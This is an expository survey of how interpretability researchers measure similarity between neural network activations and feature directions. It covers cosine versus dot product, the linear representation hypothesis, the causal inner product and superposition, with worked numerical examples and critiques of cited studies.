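# Similarity geometry of neural network activations and what it represents

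## Activations, features and what it means for two of them to be close

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. We can measure the distance between two points in this space, or the angle between the arrows drawn to them from the origin. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, infer meaning from these distances and angles. If the activations for "cat" and "dog" are close together and the activation for "car" is far away, the network may well group animals together, but that conclusion depends on many further assumptions.

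The practice began with vectors for single words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the vectors of a recurrent language model, the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", so a direction in the space corresponded to a relation between meanings. This pattern did not hold reliably for other relations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, got 75% of analogy questions ("a is to b as c is to what?") right on the usual tests but under 30% on a larger one.

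### How a layer produces an activation

The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector, and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the output comes from one artificial neuron. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what any entry will stand for. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, therefore studies the vector of a whole layer, and points out that in a plain feedforward network this vector determines everything that later layers can compute.

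Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, work a little differently. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, so a ten-token sentence has ten activations at every layer. Each vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. A layer then has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After layer ℓ it is

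h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h₀ is the embedding and each other term is the vector that one block has added. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues fold into the neighbouring weights.) The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no inherent meaning. Every block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector, so, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Rotation changes the coordinates but preserves lengths, distances and angles, which is a decent but incomplete argument for studying the geometry and ignoring the coordinates. It is incomplete because stretching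 the space would change the angles, and the matrices could be adjusted to compensate nearly as well. Inside an MLP, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes such coordinates as a privileged basis, in which a single neuron can be a meaningful unit.

### Three ways to measure closeness

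Take three invented activations with two dimensions each: cat = (4, 3), dog = (12, 5) and car = (0, 5).

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For cat and dog it is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 63. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the points, which here is √(8² + 2²), or about 8.2. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. The cat vector has length 5 and the dog vector length 13, so the cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors with the same direction, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones, and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

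| Pair | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 63 | 8.2 | 0.97 |
| cat, car | 15 | 4.5 | 0.60 |
| dog, car | 25 | 12.0 | 0.38 |

The three measures rank the pairs in three different orders. The cat is most similar to the dog by cosine but closer to the car by distance, because the dog vector is long. The dot product ranks dog and car above cat and car, again only because of the dog vector's length. The squared distance between a and b equals the squared length of a, plus the squared length of b, minus twice their dot product. So if all the vectors have the same length, the three measures rank the pairs in the same order. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether length carries information, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

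### Concepts, features and the linear hypothesis

From here on, a concept is a category or property that people can name, such as "dog" or "written in French". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Other writers define these terms differently. Barez and colleagues allow concepts that have no human description, and use "feature" for the geometric structure inside the network. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, and it exists even if no network represents it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the complaint that machine-learning researchers use "feature" both for the thing inside the network and for what that thing represents. We use "feature" for what is represented and "feature direction"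 for the thing inside the network that represents it.

A network could have one feature for dogs, or forty for breeds and none for dogs in general, or features that match nothing in any dictionary. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last possibility, arguing that a network's internal state has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions people could write. This proves that features without a human concept are possible, but the paper leaves it to experiment to find out whether trained networks have any.

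How would a feature sit in a vector? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which treats an activation as approximately a weighted sum:

h(x) ≈ z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_m(x)a_m.

Here x is the input, z_i(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in it, and a_i is the feature direction, a vector that stays the same for all inputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If an activation extends far along the furriness direction, the network represents the input as very furry at that layer. In this view, length carries information because a stronger feature contributes a longer vector.

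The equation can be read in two ways, and Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), admits that his team's earlier definition conflated them. One reading is that every feature is a single line in space. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense: two features together give the sum of their vectors, and a more intense feature gives a longer vector. Olah cares about the second and is willing to give up the first, so a feature could fill a plane or trace a curve and still count as linear. The first can also hold without the second. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes directions along which a network stores a coordinate, such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling the cosine gives a different angle, or no valid angle, rather than more of the same property.

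Whether the hypothesis is true depends on how strongly it is stated. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list circles for days of the week and spirals for numbers. The weak version, that some features are linear, has plenty of support, but it is hard to see what could refute it, because a defender can always say that a nonlinear feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues prefer claims about a specific model, layer, feature and data set. That seems right, and it applies equally to claims about similarity.

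### Points and directions

Researchers use "the geometry" of a network to mean either of two things. One is the geometry of points, which are the activations for different inputs, with a new point for every token of every text. The other is the geometry of directions that stay fixed as the inputs change. These are the feature directions and the vectors researchers obtain when they use their tools to look for them.

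Closeness between two activations does not imply closeness between feature directions, or the reverse. Suppose a network has three perpendicular feature directions of length 1, for "animal", "cat" and "dog". A text about a cat has the activation 3 × animal + 1 × cat, and a text about a dog has 3 × animal + 1 × dog. The cosine between the two activations is 9/10, while the cosine between the cat and dog directions is zero. The activations are similar because the texts share a strong feature, whether or not the features that distinguish them are similar. In general, the dot product of two activations is a sum over all pairs of features i and j. Each term is the value of feature i in the first input, times the value of feature j in the second, times the dot product of the two features' directions. Two activations can therefore be close because the inputs share features or because different features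 have overlapping directions, and an analyst cannot tell which from the dot product alone.

A feature can also have two different directions. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that adds a feature to the activation from the vector used to read it back out, and illustrate the difference with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. As an illustrative calculation, if the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (1, 1), a text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 has the activation (5, 3). The dot product with (1, −1) recovers the cat value, 2, and the dot product with (0, 1) recovers the happy value, 3. Both readouts are exact, yet the two feature directions have a cosine of 0.71 while the two readout vectors have a cosine of −0.71. Whether "cat" and "happy" count as similar in this network therefore depends on which pair of vectors is compared.

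More generally, accurate linear reading requires each readout vector to be roughly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions, but the feature directions need not be perpendicular to each other. A network can therefore store features at angles that an analyst would not expect, including when it stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

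A linear probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict a labelled property from activations. It learns a weight vector w and a constant b, and its prediction is w · h + b, so w is a readout vector in the sense just described. How well a probe works can depend on how the property is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes that distinguished black stones from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

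A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up vectors from a large learned dictionary, weighted by those coefficients. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, which keeps most of them at zero. Each dictionary vector is a candidate feature direction, and a researcher looks at the inputs that give it a nonzero coefficient and proposes a label.

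An intervention changes the activation itself before the rest of the network runs. It can add a multiple of some direction, remove a direction, or paste in part of the activation from another input. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues (2024) increased the strength of an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

### Three things that "represents" can mean

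Someone who writes that the geometry of a layer represents the days of the week may be making any of three claims.

One is that an analyst can decode the day from the activation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, count any internal state that carries information about something as a representation in the loosest sense. Their stricter sense requires the information to be in a usable format, and their standard example of evidence for this is success with a linear probe. However, a successful probe doesn't show that the distances between activations reflect the order of the week. If a network gave each day its own perpendicular direction, a probe could read the day without error, but all seven activations would be equally far apart, so Monday would be no nearer to Tuesday than to Friday.

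Another claim is that distances between activations mirror relations among the things represented, so that neighbouring days of the week are near each other, including Sunday and Monday. Hewitt and Manning (2019) made such a claim about grammar, recovering the distances between words in a sentence's parse tree from a model's activations. The distances matched only after a fitted linear transformation, so the claim was about a learned distance, not the raw distance between activations. It also matters which relation the distances are supposed to mirror. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, compares ten mathematical frameworks by what they let a thinker do with concepts, and finds that geometry supports graded similarity directly but needs extra machinery for inference. One reason is that distance is the same in both directions, while entailment need not be, since being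 a dog entails being an animal but not the reverse.

The last claim is that the network uses the geometry when it acts on the day of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues tested this for circular representations in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They moved the hidden state along the circle while the model did modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as the days of a week do), and the answers changed as predicted. A probe could not have shown this because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on behaviour.

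A further difficulty with distances is that a network processes one text at a time and never computes how far apart its activations for two texts are. The analyst computes that distance, and it can matter to the network's behaviour only through something the network does compute, for example if later weights respond in nearly the same way to nearby points.

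## How the choice of measure decides what counts as similar

Measures disagree partly because vectors differ in length, as with cat, dog and car. In addition, training often doesn't fully determine the vectors, which makes the cosines between them partly arbitrary. Two models can make identical predictions on every input and still have different angles between their vectors.

### Rescaling that leaves predictions unchanged

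Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this problem in recommender systems, which predict what a person will watch or buy. They studied matrix factorisation models, in which the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts how much the user will like the item. After training, people often compare two items by the cosine between their vectors, although training did not use that cosine.

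Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. A user with the vector (3, 2) gets the predictions 5 and 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), the user becomes (1, 2), and the predictions are still 5 and 1. But the cosine between the items is now (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. If we instead divide the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the cosine is −0.8. In general, multiplying the items' first coordinate by s and dividing the users' by s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), so we can get any cosine strictly between −1 and 1 without changing the predictions.

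Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on the regularisation, a penalty on large values that discourages overfitting. Let X be the table of users' past choices, let the rows of B be the item vectors, and let the rows of XA be the user vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two training objectives:

- a penalty on the product: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

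With the product penalty, the objective depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, so we can replace A by AD and B by BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, without changing its value. With separate penalties, this replacement changes the objective, so the solution is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines.

Under the product penalty, when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Another choice of D gives quite different similarities but the same recommendations. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items that fell into five clusters. Three moderate rescalings of one solution gave three visibly different tables of item similarity. Separate penalties gave a single table, but Steck and colleagues leave open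 whether it is the best guide to meaning.

The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because each layer may be regularised differently, but they did not test this.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the mismatch between the training objective and the measure. Bouhsine argues that if training holds every vector at length 1, the freedom to rescale disappears and cosine is meaningful. Normalising afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the directions. The advice is sensible, but the proof has a gap. If the two items above have length 1, multiplying their first coordinates by 3/√5 and their second by 1/√5 keeps both at length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, since its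 length would change. A catalogue with many items in varied directions will normally rule it out too, so the conclusion probably holds for the systems Bouhsine has in mind, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions and normalises its vectors during training.

One could instead justify a measure by how well it works. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, trained text-search models with cosine, with the dot product, and with hybrids that normalise only the query or only the document. The length of a query's vector multiplies all of that query's scores equally, so only the lengths of the document vectors can change the ranking. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, the encoder Contriever scored 12.7 when the measure kept document length and 7.4 with cosine. Cosine did better on tasks in which the two inputs have interchangeable roles,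 such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. On another search benchmark, a model built on Qwen3-0.6B and trained on the smaller of two training sets also did better with cosine, scoring 42.6 compared with 15.4 with the dot product.

These results support using a measure together with a way of training. But interpretability researchers usually study existing networks, whose inner layers were not trained to be compared by cosine similarity.

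### Narrow cones and dominant coordinates

Ethayarajh (2019) measured the cosine similarity between contextual word vectors from three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found that the vectors were anisotropic, meaning that they occupied a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. As a result, even unrelated words had high cosine similarity.

A large component shared by all activations can make every pair look similar under cosine similarity. Suppose four invented words have the activations (1, 0, 10), (−1, 0, 10), (0, 1, 10) and (0, −1, 10). The cosine between the first two is 99/101 and the cosine between the first and third is 100/101, so every pair looks nearly identical. Subtracting the mean vector, (0, 0, 10), changes these cosines to −1 and 0. Ethayarajh instead subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which makes the scores easier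 to interpret but doesn't change their order.

Centring fails if a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, because those coordinates then dominate every dot product. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced much of the anisotropy in transformers to a handful of such coordinates, which affected cosine much more than the models' behaviour. They recommended standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It is easy to check whether a few coordinates dominate, because a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses this sum after transforming the vectors to statistically independent axes, so that each term measures how much meaning two vectors share along one axis.

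Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a regression on 2,710 pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning. The cosine between the two uses was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. For a word a thousand times as common as another, the cosine would therefore be about 0.1 lower, with no difference in meaning between the two uses.

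Each correction in effect creates a new measure, and the right one depends on the model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) therefore proposes a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested whether sentence vectors that are close together perform similarly on linguistic tasks. Using four models of the BERT family, they represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, by the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and by the vector of one random token. They then trained simple classifiers on each kind of vector for 216 tasks. In Electra and DeBERTa, the average and the special-token vector were almost perpendicular but performed very similarly. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close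 together, yet their performance differed widely.

Nastase and Merlo conclude that cosine is too shallow to detect shared linguistic information. I think their result supports a narrower claim, because they compared two vectors for the same sentence, whereas most uses of cosine compare two sentences under one kind of vector. A constant offset could also explain the Electra result. If all the averages contain one large fixed vector and all the special-token vectors contain another, perpendicular to it, their cosines will be near zero even if the parts that vary between sentences are identical. In a further experiment, Nastase and Merlo trained a system to detect phrase structure from one kind of vector, tested it on the others, and concluded that all three kinds encode the structure in the same way. This is consistent with a constant offset but doesn't isolate one.

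### A measure derived from the output vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a measure that follows from a stated principle. They start from the last step of a language model. The model turns the context x into a final activation λ(x) and has a fixed output vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

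If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, the dot products between them stay the same, and so do the output probabilities. The recommender allowed a similar change, but A can shear the space as well as stretch it. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it cannot single out one set of angles as correct. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) distinguishes versions of the linear representation hypothesis by which representations they treat as the same.

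Park and colleagues call concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Male/female and English/French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English/French and English/Russian are not. Park and colleagues also require separable concepts to have perpendicular directions, and they look for an inner product (a generalised dot product) that makes them so. Any inner product has the form aᵀMb for some symmetric positive definite matrix M, so the task is to find M.

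Let g_W be the direction of concept W among the output vectors, for example the direction shared by γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man").

1. Perpendicularity requires g_WᵀMg_Z = 0 for separable concepts W and Z. It follows that Mg_W is a vector we can add to the final activation to change W without changing Z.
2. Pick a word at random from the vocabulary. Learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues therefore assume that the word's scores on the two concepts, (Mg_W) · γ and (Mg_Z) · γ, are uncorrelated.
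3. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, this assumption says that g_WᵀMΣMg_Z = 0.
4. With M = Σ⁻¹, the product MΣM equals M, and the equations in steps 1 and 3 become the same equation.

The result is the causal inner product, aᵀΣ⁻¹b. Other choices of M also satisfy both conditions, with one free positive number for each dimension. Park and colleagues admit they have no principle for setting these numbers and take the simplest case.

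Using Σ⁻¹ is the same as whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening gives every direction variance 1 and, unlike standardising, removes correlations between coordinates. It also undoes arbitrary rescaling. For example, if the vocabulary consists of the four vectors (±1, ±1), its covariance is the identity matrix, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Stretching the first coordinate by 3 changes the variances to 9 and 1, so the causal inner product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1 = 0, as before. I think this invariance is a better argument for the measure than the assumption about random words. However, the measure depends on the vocabulary, in which a rare token counts as much as a common one, and Park and colleagues do not extend it to the activations of intermediate layers.

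Tests of the causal inner product on LLaMA-2 covered 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair lined up with the direction computed from the other pairs much better than the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most concept directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, apart from blocks of related concepts such as verb forms and pairs of languages. Interventions using these directions also worked. For example, after "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and removed "king" from the top five, without changing the relative probability of "king" and "King". Later work, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), still uses the causal inner product.

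### Hierarchies in real and invented categories

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so it doesn't fit the scheme of paired words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such concepts. It estimates a vector for each category from the whitened output vectors of the category's words. The theory predicts that the step from the "animal" vector to the "mammal" vector is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, so adding the step makes the output more specific without making it more or less about animals. It also predicts that alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four), and that hierarchies of categories form polytopes, solids with flat faces, built from these simplices. Park and colleagues report that these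 predictions hold in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English word meanings.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the same shapes appear almost everywhere. Its experiments used Park and colleagues' own code on invented categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories were also perpendicular in the predicted way and formed simplices. Animal categories gave the same results when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors.

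The post explains this with a vocabulary of six letters in a space with at least six dimensions. Whitening can make all the letter vectors perpendicular, whatever their original angles. The made-up category "blegg" contains a, b and c, while "lant" contains only a. Each category is represented by the average of its members, so the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The step from blegg to lant is (2a − b − c)/3, and its dot product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The step is exactly perpendicular to the blegg vector, as predicted, but only because the list of bleggs contains the list of lants.

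Real vocabularies have more words than the space has dimensions, so whitening cannot make every pair perpendicular. But in d dimensions the cosine between two random vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so we should expect vectors to be nearly perpendicular even without special structure. Simplices are even less informative, since any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

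The post also reports a test with emotion words, in which words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis. It cites this as a sign that whitening destroys real relations, because opposites should score below zero. I find this less convincing than the evidence from invented categories, since words for joy and sadness have much in common as words for emotions. A reader's comment under the post raises a problem for both sides. The calculation of the "animal" direction already includes the mammal words, so a plot in which those words score high on both axes shows little, whether the categories are real or invented.

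Park and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their conference talk includes a comparison relevant to the objection. The slides show distances in the WordNet tree alongside the cosines between concept vectors and the cosines between shuffled vectors. The shuffled vectors provide a null baseline, which is the result of the same procedure on data with the structure of interest removed. Much of the work on LLaMA-2 is also unaffected by the objection. That work compared word pairs with a baseline of random pairs, and it tested each pair against a direction calculated without that pair.

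Comparing with random output vectors tests whether training produced a pattern, while comparing with invented word lists tests whether meaning did. For hierarchies, the invented lists also need to contain one another in the same way as the real ones. In the six-letter example, the cosine between "lant" and "blegg" is 1/√3, or 0.58, only because they share a letter. Parent and child categories will therefore look similar in any vocabulary, and a shuffle that breaks up the overlap between lists will exaggerate how strong the real hierarchy is. A fairer shuffle would reassign vectors among the words and leave the lists unchanged. If the tree is clearer in the real data than in the shuffled data, that would be evidence of learned structure, which *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces to the statistics of text.

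### Writing and reading along different directions

Even after choosing a measure and a baseline, one has to decide which vectors to compare. As with "cat" and "happy", a feature's direction can differ from its readout vector. Garg and colleagues call these the representation vector and the probe vector, and prove that the two can be almost perpendicular. At the same time, the directions of unrelated features can all be nearly parallel, and so can all their readout vectors.

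Their construction starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂, …, one for each feature, and two more unit vectors, p and q, that are nearly perpendicular to all of those and to each other. Let the feature directions be aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and the readout vectors be bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. (The proof also allows values other than 3.) The dot product of bᵢ with aᵢ is about 1, and with any other feature direction it is about 0, so bᵢ reads out feature i. Yet each aᵢ and bᵢ has length about √10, so the cosine between a feature's direction and its own readout vector is about 1/10, while the cosine between the directions of any two different features is about 9/10.

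The cosines of 0.9 between all the feature directions come entirely from p, which carries no information about which feature is present, so they don't show that the features are closely related. The feature directions form a narrow cone, as the activations did, and subtracting the mean direction would remove it.

A feature's two vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, can point in very different directions if they are long. If reading is exact, their dot product is 1, so their cosine is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. Garg and colleagues show that if no vector is longer than γ and the reading error stays below ε, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, each feature's two vectors converge, and the vectors of different features become perpendicular. Penalties on large weights during training might push a network towards this case, but the propositions don't establish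 how close trained networks come to it.

Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure whether a sparse autoencoder's encoder weights or its decoder vectors give a feature's true direction. In their account, the decoder supplies the feature direction and the encoder supplies the readout vector.

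## Why related features point in similar directions

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A language model probably represents many more features than its activation space has dimensions, so some feature directions have to overlap (superposition). An active feature then changes the measured value of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own (interference). The earliest account treated interference as noise and the angle between two features as an accident of fitting many directions into the space. Later work found that related features point in similar directions too often for the angles to be accidental, and that the interference between them can be useful.

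### Interference as noise

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small autoencoders in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here the input is a list of d feature values, f₁ to f_d. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than d, and the transpose of W expands them again. Column i of W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i. In the notation of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the rebuilt value of feature i is

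f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all other features. Training sets the constant bᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose two features share a single dimension, with weights 1 and −1 and no constant. If only the first feature is active, the compressed value is 1, and the decoder turns it into (1, −1). The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which gives the correct answer, (1, 0). If both features are active, the compressed value is 0, and the output is 0 for both. Opposite directions therefore work well when features are sparse (rarely active) and uncorrelated, because two such features are seldom active together.

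Five features can share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each direction has a length of about 1.2 and each constant is about −0.45. When one feature is active, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours receive interference of 0.45, which the constant cancels, and the two features on the far side receive negative interference, which the ReLU removes. The decoder therefore recovers any single feature exactly. But if two non-neighbouring features are active together, the decoder outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for the inactive feature between them.

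The pentagon and the opposite pair are regular polytopes, the symmetrical figures the toy models produced. In the pentagon, each feature has a cosine of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two. If all five are equally common and independent, swapping any two doesn't change the average error. The error depends on the total interference, regardless of which features cause it, so the cosine between two features carries no information about their meaning.

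### Clusters and circles in trained models

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier SAE studies in which plots of feature directions from trained language models showed neighbourhoods of related features. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged on a circle in the right order, which is more remarkable than seven related features just lying close together.

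In 2024, critics used such findings to argue more generally that the toy-model account is incomplete. If it were complete, every feature in a network could be given a new random direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, and the resulting space would be as good as the original as long as each feature stayed active on the same inputs. But the scrambled space would lack the original's clusters and circles, which later layers might depend on. Copying the original directions would restore this structure, but a large matrix of numbers doesn't explain why the features are where they are.

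It is less clear how much of this structure consists of neat shapes. Engels and colleagues searched for shapes by grouping SAE features whose decoder vectors had high cosine similarity and plotting the activations each group reconstructed. By one team member's account, they looked at about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, and only the groups for days of the week and months seemed clearly interesting. Grouping features by how often they fired together had produced no interesting groups. The search could have missed shapes that don't show up in two-dimensional plots, and people who already know about circles in modular addition are likely to notice circles. Still, clusters of related features seem common and circles rare, so an explanation should address the clusters first.

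### When interference helps

If two features again share one dimension, but both now have the weight 1/√2, the input (1, 1) is compressed to √2, and the decoder multiplies this by 1/√2 to recover (1, 1) exactly. The input (1, 0) is compressed to 1/√2, and the decoder outputs (0.5, 0.5), so the present feature is too weak and the absent one is a false positive. No constant can fix this, because the two outputs are identical.

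When two features share a direction, the squared error is 0 if both are active and 0.5 if only one is. When they have opposite directions, it is 2 if both are active and 0 if only one is. Sharing a direction is therefore better if both features appear together more than a quarter as often as exactly one appears. Independent features meet this condition only if each is present in over a third of all inputs, but strongly correlated features can meet it even if both are rare.

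*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* generalises this to data that vary along at most m independent patterns. For such data, the best linear autoencoder arranges the features so that the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ. In the two-feature example, if the features always appear together, each feature's own signal contributes 0.5 and the interference adds the other 0.5. The paper calls such interference constructive.

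Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. The squared weights in the example add up to 1 when the features share a direction and to 2 when they point in opposite directions. In general, the sum is m for the linear solution and about d for the solution that filters out interference with a ReLU. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard in training language models, therefore favours constructive interference. So does a tight bottleneck, where m is much smaller than d. In a test with twelve artificial features, correlated in a cycle like the months, an autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle when m was below 6, in opposite pairs when m was between 6 and 10, and perpendicular to each other when m was 12.

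The main experiment uses the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each training example covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only which of the words occur there, so each word is a feature with the value 0 or 1. The features in this bag-of-words setup have realistic correlations and, unlike the true features of a language model, are known in advance. With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them.

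The months formed a circle because "January" appears in the same passages as "February" and "December" more often than "August". "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months that they accompany. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed its value as about 0.2 instead of 1. When related words such as "December" were also present, they supplied much of the missing value, and interference improved the result in 81% of the validation examples that contained "Christmas". If all twelve months occur in a passage, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel because they point in directions all around the circle. If related words occur without "Christmas", a negative constant and the ReLU suppress most of the false positive, so the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described also operates for this word.

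Recovery that depends on the ReLU is the more common mechanism. In the model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, presumably fell short of the standard even with the ReLU. But words that the autoencoder reconstructed badly still formed sensible clusters. If a word's direction is close to those of other medical terms, the model may have stored only that the word is medical and lost which word it was.

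It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct which words are present is bound to reflect which words occur together. A two-layer transformer also developed clusters and a circle of months, but it was trained on nearly the same task, listing the words that had appeared so far. The experiments show that correlation and compression are enough to produce the geometry, but they do not rule out other causes in a model that predicts the next word.

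### Features that code a value

Some circles appear without any correlation in the data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small network that learned addition modulo 113 from data in which each pair of numbers occurred only once. No two numbers appeared together more often than chance would predict, yet the network arranged the numbers in circles.

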